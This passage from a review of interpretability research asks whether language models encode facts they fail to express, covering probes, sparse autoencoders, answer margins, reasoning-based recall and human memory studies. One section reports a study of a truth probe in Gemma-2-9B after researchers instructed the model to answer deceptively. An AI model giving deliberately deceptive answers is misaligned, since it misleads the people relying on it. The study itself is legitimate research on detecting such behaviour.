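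The thresholds also apply to averages over whole relations. If 10 of a relation's 100 pairs co-occur 9,910 times each and the other 90 co-occur 10 times each, the average is 1,000, although nine-tenths of the pairs are rare. Oskvig and her birthplace, which co-occur 400 times, could therefore belong to a relation with an excellent linear map, but the map would not show that the model knows where she was born. Merullo and colleagues found that W and b worked about as well when fitted to examples the model had answered wrongly. A linear map seems to describe how a model handles a relation in general rather than which facts it gets right.

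Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size. OLMo-1B, the smallest, needed the most co-occurrences, as expected, but the thresholds for OLMo-7B and GPT-J differ by a factor of two even though the models are similar in size. The two models were trained on different text, and the researchers counted GPT-J's exposures differently. Also, 1,000 co-occurrences are not necessarily 1,000 statements of the fact. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42.

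Merullo and colleagues also say it is unclear whether models form linear representations of common concepts more often than of rare ones, or whether researchers just find the common ones more easily.

### Unequal signals for equally useful features

Some features can be much easier to detect in a network than others, even when the network has learned them all perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to compute two unrelated features of a list. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each feature determined only one output, so both had the same role. The networks learned to compute both without error on new lists.

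*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what this means for neuroscience, reports how much of the variation among hidden states each feature explained. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variation kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Complexity also contributes, because a network can compute a complicated feature through different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns in the hidden states. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all these patterns and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

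Frequency also had an effect. In another experiment, some features were present in half of the training examples and others in a tenth. The networks again made no errors, but the rarer features explained less of the variation than equally difficult common ones. Some of this difference comes from how variation is calculated. A feature that is present with probability p and moves the hidden state by a distance d contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variation, which is 0.25d² for a feature present half the time and 0.09d² for one present a tenth of the time. The common feature would contribute about 2.8 times as much even if the network represented both equally strongly.

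A network could still use a feature whose signal was weak. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden states along the direction for the hard feature, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every test example without affecting its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than the easy feature required. But when they simplified the hidden states in a common way, by keeping only the two directions with the most variation, they lost the hard feature completely and kept the easy one intact. Someone looking at a plot of those two directions would think the network had learned only the easy task.

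Researchers therefore can't judge how important a piece of knowledge is to a model by the strength of its signal. A common fact may stand out because the model learned it early and encounters it often, while a rare fact with a faint signal may determine the answer whenever someone asks about it. A probe is less prone to this problem than a method that looks for the largest variation, because researchers train it on the property they want to find. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the output layer reads both features linearly, so a linear probe could too. But with few training examples or noisy hidden states, a probe is still more likely to miss the fainter signal.

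Merullo and colleagues' causality score counts changed answers rather than variation, so a fact can't get a high score just by having a large signal. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the facts or may retrieve them in several ways that no single W can capture, as may be the case for stars and constellations.

The biases aren't universal. In one kind of image network, shape explained more variation than colour, though colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured hard features. The networks were also much smaller than language models and trained on separate labels rather than ordinary text. Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop studying hidden states. They treat a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing it alters the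 system's behaviour as expected.

### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers train it to find. To look for concepts they haven't specified in advance, researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network with two layers. The first layer turns a hidden state into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and the second is trained to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each entry is called a *feature*, and many features are active only when the text concerns one recognisable thing.

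In 2024, Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on hidden states from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature in the largest responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The researchers also checked whether the features covered whole families of concepts. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but even in the largest autoencoder, the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They may have missed some, because they looked only at the five most active features for each borough. Still, the absence of a feature clearly didn't mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

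Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million features in use, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an autoencoder would need around a billion features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

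The way these tools learn helps explain the pattern. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and every concept it leaves out adds to its error. If a concept is present in a fraction f of tokens and contributes a vector of length a to the hidden state, leaving it out adds about f × a² to the average error. Suppose a country comes up once in 10,000 tokens and a borough once in 50 million, with vectors of the same length. Leaving out the borough adds 5,000 times less error than leaving out the country. Leaving out a weakly represented concept also adds little error, because a is small. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues warned that sparse autoencoders may neglect weakly represented features that matter to a model's computations.

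An autoencoder can also represent a concept by combining features. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A model's knowledge of a London borough might likewise appear as a combination of features for London, local government and a part of the city.

Anthropic trained its autoencoders on text similar to Claude's own training data, so the frequencies can't show whether a rare concept lacks a feature because the model represents it weakly or because it is rare in the autoencoder's training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a case where the concept was rare in the autoencoder's own data. The autoencoder, trained on hidden states from pictures of birds, learned no feature for purple underparts, which very few of the pictures showed.

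In ordinary sparse autoencoder training, an isolated feature that is active in a fraction f of inputs gets updates proportional to f. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a method that divides out this factor, and reports that it improves learning of rare features in artificial data with 16,384 known features. The method speeds up learning but doesn't enlarge the autoencoder, so an autoencoder with too few features would still have to leave some concepts out.

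Sparse autoencoders can also help to separate what a probe detects from what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open model that they had told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke the probe's direction down into an autoencoder's features and ranked the features by how closely they matched that direction. They then ranked the features again by how strongly a small change in each one affected the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features.

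Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the answer margin changed 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's output. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers changed against 8.5 percent. Some difference was to be expected because the researchers selected the shared features partly for their effect on the answer margin.

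In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Removing them mainly made the model answer "True" less often, and the changed answers were not generally more truthful.

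## Do models encode facts that they fail to express?

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers compare it with the information they can find in the model's hidden states.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares two probes trained on a model's hidden states, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model will choose. The second probe's accuracy often exceeded 90 percent, and the two probes' predictions diverged. But a probe trained on right answers may learn how right options tend to differ from wrong ones, so this result alone doesn't show that the model had stored the facts.

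### Ranking many answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define *hidden knowledge* in a way that doesn't rest on a single answer. They collect many plausible answers to a question, give each one a score, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal method can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gets a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant amount.

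One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B included two right ones and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The table leaves out two of the wrong answers, "Stellantis" and "BMW engines".

| Scoring method | Volvo Buses (right) | Volvo (right) | BMW (wrong) | BMW Group (wrong) | K |
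|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3/8 |
| Probability of calling it correct | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8/8 |

The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 percent chance of being right, so a 50 percent cutoff would reject every answer. This does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

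The full study covered three open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model grade them. For 64 percent of questions, the expected answer from Wikidata wasn't among the 1,000, so they added it. Their internal method was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions. It used the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer to predict whether the answer was right.

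The probe got a higher K than all three external methods for every model and relation. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than the best external score (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

For 56 percent of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. In some of these cases, which made up 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. This would rarely happen by chance, at least for questions about spouses, where the models gave an average of over 200 different answers per question. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only cases where the model also gave the added answer a probability below 1 percent.

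The practical gain was much smaller than 40 percent. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32 percent if the expected answer had always been among the samples.

Part of the gap may come from how Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe. Its correct examples were the model's own first choices that matched Wikidata word for word. Its wrong examples came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words much more common. The probe may therefore have learned, in part, to prefer tidy names to odd ones, which would favor the answers that the researchers added by hand, since those were tidy names from Wikidata. Many of the wrong candidates were presumably tidy too, so this preference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Adding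 other people's spouses from Wikidata as wrong candidates would test this explanation.

They also didn't check whether the models' training data contained these facts. A probe could rank the right author first because the name suits the book's language and period, which is easier than producing the name without a list of candidates.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered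 YES every time, so it was right half the time.

The *answer margin* is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, and the model answers YES when the margin is above zero. Villuri and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one. Like K, this measure counts pairs, but it compares answers across the whole test. The result was 0.887, where guessing would give 0.5. A linear probe reached 0.964 on logical structures it wasn't trained on.

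Suppose a valid conclusion gets a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one gets 2.5. The model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero, even though the valid conclusion's margin is higher. In the real test, all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues raised the cutoff for YES from 0 to about 2.93 without changing anything inside the model, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent.

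The distance between the two groups explains the size of the improvement. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 within-group standard deviations apart. If both groups form bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the averages is 0.86 standard deviations from each and puts 80.5 percent of each group on the correct side.

The researchers set the cutoff using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked just as well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Changing the wording of the prompt also requires estimating the cutoff again.

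Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average margin nearly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82 percent, while the order of the margins changed much less. Letting the model reason before it answered raised accuracy to 90 percent. No single cutoff on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation that the direct answer lacked.

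#### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the probe with the margin gives three possible diagnoses when a model's answers are no better than guessing:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A different cutoff |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that only reads the hidden states |

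Real cases can be mixtures. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe still ranked conclusions better than the margin did, by 0.076. The difference was about 0.01 in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Information classed as "absent" may also be present but missed by a linear probe.

A probe can score near 1 even if the model has not followed the logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were less plausible sentences. So they built a second test in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Every wrong position was the true end of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether the statement was true. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the signal was nearly absent.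 On paths of two or three steps, they scored 0.59 and 0.70. This gap is larger than in the logic test, so more of the available signal went unexpressed.

#### When the text gives the answer away

Many earlier probing studies had models write their own answers, and Villuri and colleagues tested that design too. They had models write conclusions, then tried to predict which ones were right from ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. With two language models judging correctness, these features scored 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, while a probe on its hidden states scored 0.818. The visible features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments, which can be spotted without looking inside the network.

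When the researchers instead marked a conclusion as right if it shared enough keywords with the expected one, the probe did about as well as the visible features (0.856 against 0.870). But keyword overlap is a property of the text, so a probe can predict these labels without detecting whether the conclusion is right.

### A bad cutoff can't explain the first result

Villuri and colleagues tested models on reasoning from premises in the prompt, which required no stored facts. Their experiment shows how a judgment encoded in a model's hidden states can fail to reach its answer, but not whether the same happens with stored facts, such as who wrote an obscure book.

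Their main explanation also doesn't work for *Inside-Out*. The second external method in the Volvo table asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct, and compares its scores for two letters, A for correct and B for incorrect. If m is the score for A minus the score for B, the method gives

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This rises whenever m rises, so it ranks the answers in the same order as the margin. Adding 4.6, or any other number, to every margin leaves that order and K unchanged. The offset could even differ between questions, because K only compares answers to the same question. A bad cutoff therefore can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found.

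Villuri and colleagues also found that when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margins of larger models sometimes reversed. In one arrangement, where B meant that the conclusion followed, the 4-billion-parameter model's ranking score was 0.03, which is almost perfectly wrong. The letters in *Inside-Out* can't have caused a complete reversal, because the method that used them beat the other two external methods. But they may have weakened that method and so widened the gap. Repeating the study with YES and NO, and with a baseline given only the text of the answers, would show how much of the 40 percent remains.

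### Adding the training data

Ye and colleagues addressed the missing check on exposure in LUMOS, using OLMo 2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They sort answers into a grid:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Robust memorization | Knowledge attrition |
| Not seen in training | Systematic generalization | Epistemic void |

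Ye and colleagues then divide each cell using internal measures. If a model gets a seen fact wrong but the internal score is high, they call this latent knowledge. If the score is low, they say that training has erased the fact. A low score can't show this, because the model may never have stored the fact, which is likely if the fact appeared only once.

Ye and colleagues counted an entity as rare if an exact search found its name once in the training data. Another language model wrote four-option questions from the passages. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option 54 percent of the time for rare entities and 87 percent for common ones. A linear probe scored 84 percent on the rare entities, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express.

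Ye and colleagues trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, labeled "correct" or "incorrect". The 84 percent is the average probability that the probe gave to right answers in the test, not a share of facts. A useless probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same score. The chance level also differs between the two measures, and is 25 percent for a choice of four options. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the measures aren't directly comparable and rely on rankings within each one, but the rankings are also problematic. The 32-billion-parameter model was right about common entities 92 percent of the time, the best result in the comparison, but its probe score for them was 72 percent, the worst.

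In a fairer comparison from the same study, a second classifier, SAPLMA, scored all four options from the hidden states and picked the highest. On rare entities, it chose correctly 76 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model, 22 points more than the model itself. The gap fell to 11 points at 32 billion parameters. For common entities in the smallest model, it was only 4 points. This pattern fits the claim that models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them.

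However, part of the gap comes from how the two are scored. The model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers to each question, ten of them randomly sampled, while the classifier makes one choice per question. On rare entities, the smallest model gave its most common answer only 74 percent of the time, so a majority vote might have scored above 54 percent.

A more serious problem is that the classifier also outperforms the model on questions about events after March 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. On one set, drawn from Wikipedia articles on current events, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 48 percent of the time and the classifier 67 percent. That gap of about 20 points is nearly as large as the one for rare entities. On a second set of questions about later events, the gap was 13 points. Some of the questions may be answerable from older knowledge, and the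 classifier may also have learned what right options tend to look like. Estimating hidden knowledge from the gap on rare entities therefore requires subtracting the classifier's advantage on comparable unseen facts.

These figures come from the study's appendix. For the main results, Ye and colleagues used a filtered set of unseen questions. They asked all three models each question 11 times without answer options and discarded it if any model ever got it right. They wanted to remove questions that the models could answer from older knowledge, but they admit that this selects for questions the models fail. They didn't filter the seen questions this way.

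Some results depend heavily on the filter. The largest model answered 44 percent of the filtered current-events questions correctly and 61 percent of the unfiltered ones. When asked to reason and then judge whether its own answers were correct, it was right about 49 percent of the time on filtered unseen questions, which is no better than guessing, compared with 64 percent on unfiltered ones and about 84 percent on questions from academic papers in its training data. The drop to chance is therefore largely due to the filter, though some difference between seen and unseen facts remains without it.

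### Letting the model think first

If a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it directly, another way of reaching the answer should sometimes work. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off, using two sets of questions and sampling up to 100 answers to each question in each mode. It counted a question as answered if at least one attempt was right. Reasoning raised the share of questions answered for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in one case. Most questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out step by step.

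To find out why reasoning helped, researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one of the two question sets, the share of single answers that were right rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation made a difference. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens didn't help further, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

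The content of the reasoning accounts for much of the rest. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had mentioned, deleted statements that gave the answer away, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. However, reasoning that contained made-up facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

These results are consistent with models storing facts that they fail to retrieve, but a model could also use related facts to guess the answer. A model that recalls a singer's country and decade has fewer record labels to choose from, and with 100 attempts it only has to guess right once.

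Calderon and colleagues' evidence is less open to this objection because they required a majority of right answers. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model could complete from the original passage but not recall in answer to plain questions. It recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that a model couldn't complete from the passage. However, facts that a model can complete may be easier in general, which would explain some of the difference.

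Reasoning improved recall most for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro could complete 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it could complete but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may be facts that the right prompt would bring out. *Inside-Out* can't rule this out, because it used only one wording per question and had models answer without reasoning first. An answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts at one prompt might appear quickly with another. Training may also help, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't reason in the best way for recall by default,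 and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

### An order for the tests

Suppose a model can't produce the birthplace of Maren Oskvig, the invented engineer. The tests should start with the training data and the model's answers, because probes give researchers more ways to mistake a good guess for a stored fact.

1. Search the training data for sentences that state her birthplace, and note which come in the order that the question needs. Also choose similar people who never appear in the data. Whatever success the later tests have with these people must come from guessing.
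2. Ask about her birthplace in several wordings, then supply a training passage up to the name of the town. If the model reliably produces "Tartu" from one of these prompts, and does much worse on the comparison people, it has stored the fact and the problem is retrieval.
3. Let the model reason, and separately give it meaningless filler of the same length. Check any facts that it recalls along the way, since they may have led it to a guess.
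4. Have the model judge Tartu and other plausible towns, and rank them by answer margin, using words as well as letters for the labels. If Tartu comes first but the model still rejects it or names another town, the information reaches the output scores, and the fault lies in the cutoff or in how the model generates answers.
5. Train a probe only if the margin fails. Compare it with the margin, a baseline that sees only the text, and the control tasks described earlier. It should also do better for people in the training data than for the comparison group.
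6. If the probe passes, change the hidden state in the direction it found and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

These tests need hundreds of people like Oskvig, because a model could get one ranking right by luck. If the model fails every test for someone who appears in its training data, it may never have stored her birthplace, or it may have stored it in a form that none of the tests can detect.

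Training the model again would come closer to settling whether it encodes facts it doesn't express. Researchers could invent many people, train one copy of a small model on text that states their birthplaces, and train another on the same text with those statements removed. If the first copy does better on the probe but not on the other tests, it encodes information from the statements that it doesn't express. If the two copies do equally well on every test, the first copy either never stored the birthplaces or lost them before training ended. Testing versions saved partway through training could show which happened.

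## Familiar images in human memory and in vision models

A language model can fail to answer a question about a fact that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. Decades earlier, psychologists found a similar failure in people's memory for things they see every day.

### A coin, a logo and a city gate

In *Long-Term Memory for a Common Object*, Nickerson and Adams (1979) tested how well people remember the American penny. They asked people to draw it from memory, draw it given a list of its features, pick out its real features from a longer list, find the mistake in an incorrect drawing, and choose the correct drawing from among incorrect ones. People did badly on all five tasks. When they drew the coin without the list, the median person correctly placed three of its eight main features.

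People can tell a penny from other coins by its colour and size, so they have little reason to study its design, but companies want people to notice their logos. Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015), in *The Apple of the mind's eye*, asked 85 students in Los Angeles to draw the Apple logo and scored each drawing on 14 points, such as whether the bite was on the right. One student drew it perfectly. The students then tried to pick the real logo from eight versions, which differed in the direction of the leaf, the side of the bite and the shape of the bottom. Only 47 percent chose correctly, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

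This test is demanding because a student who gets any of the three features wrong will pick the wrong logo. A student who judged each feature correctly 78 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pick the right logo 47 percent of the time (0.78³ ≈ 0.47). The students may therefore have remembered a fair amount about each feature. Blake and colleagues note that people might do much better if they had to pick Apple's logo from among other companies' logos.

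Montoro and Ruiz (2022), in *Incidental visual memory and metamemory for a famous monument*, tested 119 psychology students, aged 19 to 78, on the Puerta de Alcalá, a monumental gate at a busy crossroads in Madrid. The gate has five openings in a row, with three arches in the middle and a rectangular doorway at each end. The students drew it from memory and then ranked four pictures of it, with three to six openings, by how realistic they looked.

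| Number of openings | Students who drew it | Students who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | not offered |
| Two | 8% | not offered |
| Three | 52% | 39% |
| Four | 5% | 10% |
| Five (correct) | 16% | 45% |
| Six | 1% | 6% |

Poor drawing skills can't explain the result, because any drawing with five openings counted as correct. The students then answered a written question about how many openings the gate has. Fourteen of them gave a higher number than they had just drawn, and were wrong both times.

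The students had lived in the Madrid area for between 1 and 66 years. Neither their years there nor their own ratings of the gate's familiarity reliably predicted whether they drew or recognized it correctly. However, three of the four tests of years came close to statistical significance (p-values of 0.06 to 0.08), and only 19 students drew the gate correctly, so a modest effect is still possible. Because every student had lived there for at least a year, the comparison would also miss an effect of time if people learn all they ever will about the gate in their first few months. Montoro and Ruiz suggest comparing residents with tourists, who may look at the gate more carefully.

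Students who had lived in Madrid longer rated the gate as more familiar and were somewhat more confident that they could draw it. On average, the students rated their confidence that they would recognize it at 80 out of 100. The Apple study found similar overconfidence. A second group of 26 students rated their confidence that they could draw the logo at an average of 8.6 out of 10 before trying and 5.5 afterward.

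### Why familiar details go missing

One explanation is that people look at an object only as closely as they need to, and stop examining it once they know it. Experiments with coins support this. In *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, people studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute and then recalled it better than the penny they had used for years, even when tested a week later. Marmie and Healy (2004), in *Memory for common objects*, also found that brief deliberate study could overcome poor recall of coins, so people evidently have room in memory for these details.

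The logo and gate studies didn't measure how closely people had looked at either object. Without such a measure, explaining poor memory by inattention can become circular, because researchers can attribute any poor memory to it. This explanation resembles the prediction that training won't push language models to store a detail they never have to predict, but the resemblance doesn't show that people and models fail to store details for the same reason.

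Another explanation is that people fill gaps in memory with what such objects usually look like. A third of the people who drew the Apple logo gave it a stem, which real apples have and the logo lacks. Madrid has three other well-known gates with a central arch between doorways, which may be why so many students drew three openings. Montoro and Ruiz couldn't tell whether the students were using a general idea of a gate or remembering a particular one. The other gates also don't explain why 18 percent drew a single opening.

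Lack of practice may also contribute. People often have to recognize a monument but almost never have to draw one. This explains poor drawings better than it explains poor recognition. Montoro and Ruiz reply that people also seldom practise attending to features such as the number of arches, which is necessary for telling near-identical versions apart.

Many of the errors were the same, whereas simple forgetting would scatter them. Of the 65 students in Madrid who ranked a wrong picture first, 46 chose the one with three openings. Random choice among the wrong pictures would give about 22. Montoro and Ruiz also describe a 1983 study by Rubin and Kontis in which most people drew Abraham Lincoln facing left on the penny, although he faces right.

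*The visual Mandela effect as evidence for shared and specific false memories across people* (Prasad and Bainbridge, 2022) documents false memories that many people share about familiar images. The effect is named after a widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. A shared error suggests a shared cause, which could be a common idea of what such things look like, confusion with a similar object, or incorrect copies that many people have seen.

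### Ten exposures to match one

People do much better when they only have to tell a picture they have seen from one they haven't. In a 2008 experiment by Brady and others, people looked at 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before. In *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*, Orhan (2022) gave a similar test to Image GPT, which predicts a picture one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

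Orhan pretrained models with about 77 million parameters on either videos from cameras worn by three babies or 1.28 million photographs. Orhan then trained the models on shrunken copies of the 2,500 pictures. A model passed a test if it gave the studied picture a higher probability than the new one. After one exposure, the model pretrained on photographs passed an average of 53 percent of the tests, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The pretrained models typically needed about ten exposures to match what people achieved after one, and models without pretraining needed dozens.

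The language models in Orhan's later sentence experiments did far better after one exposure. But most of them were much larger, and their training settings were chosen to favour memory, so the difference doesn't show that pictures are harder for networks to remember than text.

The scoring may also have hidden some recognition. People found it easiest to tell a studied picture from a new one when the new one showed a different kind of object. The models usually did better when the new picture showed the same kind of object, or even the same object in a different state. After ten exposures, for example, the model pretrained on the babies' videos scored 96 percent when the new picture showed the same kind of object and 82.5 percent when it showed a different kind.

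Orhan does not explain this reversal, but one possible reason is that a model gives a plain picture a higher probability than a cluttered one before it has studied either. These initial probabilities probably differ more between pictures of different kinds of object, which would make a small gain from one exposure harder to detect. Measuring how much each picture's probability changed during training would remove this problem.

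Models four times smaller scored 51.4 percent after one exposure, about 2 points lower. From that difference, Orhan estimated that a model would need around 10¹⁹ parameters to match people after a single exposure. The estimate is very fragile because the difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. Assuming a gain of 4 points each time the size quadruples gives about 10¹³ parameters instead. Orhan also accepts that much larger models might improve abruptly.

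### Famous pictures with one false detail

A model that has learned a famous picture well could use that knowledge to notice when someone has altered it. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The test images were 1,507 versions of famous photographs, film stills, paintings and similar images altered with an AI image editor, plus 474 originals.

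In 1,359 of the altered images, the edit contradicts one fact. In one, George Orwell, who died in 1950, stands among the photographers at the 1986 World Cup final. Another shows a jet airliner in an American campaign print from 1900, and a third has "Nagoya" on the emblem of the Nagano Winter Olympics. The other 148 are controls with similar edits that contradict no recorded fact, such as an unknown bystander in Orwell's place. Two programs designed to detect traces of AI generation in pixels did little better than chance.

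A model can call a picture fake for a bad reason, so Bao and colleagues had a language model grade the explanations. For the Orwell picture, the grades would work like this:

| Grade | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| E0 | The photograph is real |
| E1 | It is fake, because the lighting looks unnatural |
| E2 | It is fake, because the man at the left edge doesn't belong |
| E3 | It is fake, and the man at the left edge is George Orwell |
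| E4 | It is fake, because Orwell died in 1950 |

A verdict counts as *knowledge-grounded* at E3 or above. The researchers also graded 206 answers by hand and agreed with the language model 95 percent of the time on whether an answer reached E3.

When asked only whether each picture was real or fake, Gemini-3.8-Flash gave knowledge-grounded verdicts on 46.6 percent of the altered images, the highest share of any model. Its share rose to 55.1 percent when it was prompted to check the people, event and era against known facts. GPT-5.6 came next with 36 percent, and 28 models stayed below 25 percent. These figures include the controls, which contain no false fact. Without them, Gemini's share would be at most 61 percent. But E3 doesn't require the model to state what is wrong. Under the stricter E4 standard, Gemini's share was 37.2 percent.

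Many correct verdicts were not knowledge-grounded. With the longer prompt, Gemini called 80.5 percent of the altered images fake, 25 points more than its share of knowledge-grounded verdicts. For most models, this prompt increased "fake" verdicts more than knowledge-grounded ones, and it also made them reject more of the originals. The models almost never gave knowledge-grounded verdicts on the controls, and they called them fake about as often as they wrongly rejected originals, so they evidently couldn't detect the editing itself.

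The models detected impossible objects far more often than impossible people. With the shorter question, Gemini gave knowledge-grounded verdicts on 79.2 percent of the altered objects and 27.5 percent of the altered people. No other model reached 10 percent on people. A model only has to recognize a jet to detect the problem in the airliner image, but it has to recognize Orwell's face to detect the problem in his.

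Bao and colleagues also asked the models, without a picture, whether each inserted person could have been at the event. Kimi-K3, a large open model, correctly said no 83.9 percent of the time. The researchers take such scores as evidence that the models know the relevant facts. But the right answer was always no, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying no. A tiny model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 100 percent even though it never gave a knowledge-grounded verdict on a picture. The strongest models probably do know when Orwell died, but this test can't establish that.

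### A new face in an old photograph

In 132 of the altered pictures, Bao and colleagues replaced a famous person's face with an invented one. When asked who was in these pictures, Kimi-K3 named the famous person in 62.1 percent of its responses. The related model Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rate, at 72.7 percent.

Bao and colleagues argue that when a model names the original person in a photograph whose face has been replaced, the name must come from what the model has learned about the original photograph. The new face can't supply the name, but the clothes, pose and setting are mostly unchanged and still help identify the original person. One of the pictures shows Harry Truman in 1948 with a newspaper that wrongly announced his defeat. Someone who knew the photograph but not Truman's face could sensibly answer "Truman", so the same answer from a model is weak evidence that it failed to use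 the edited image.

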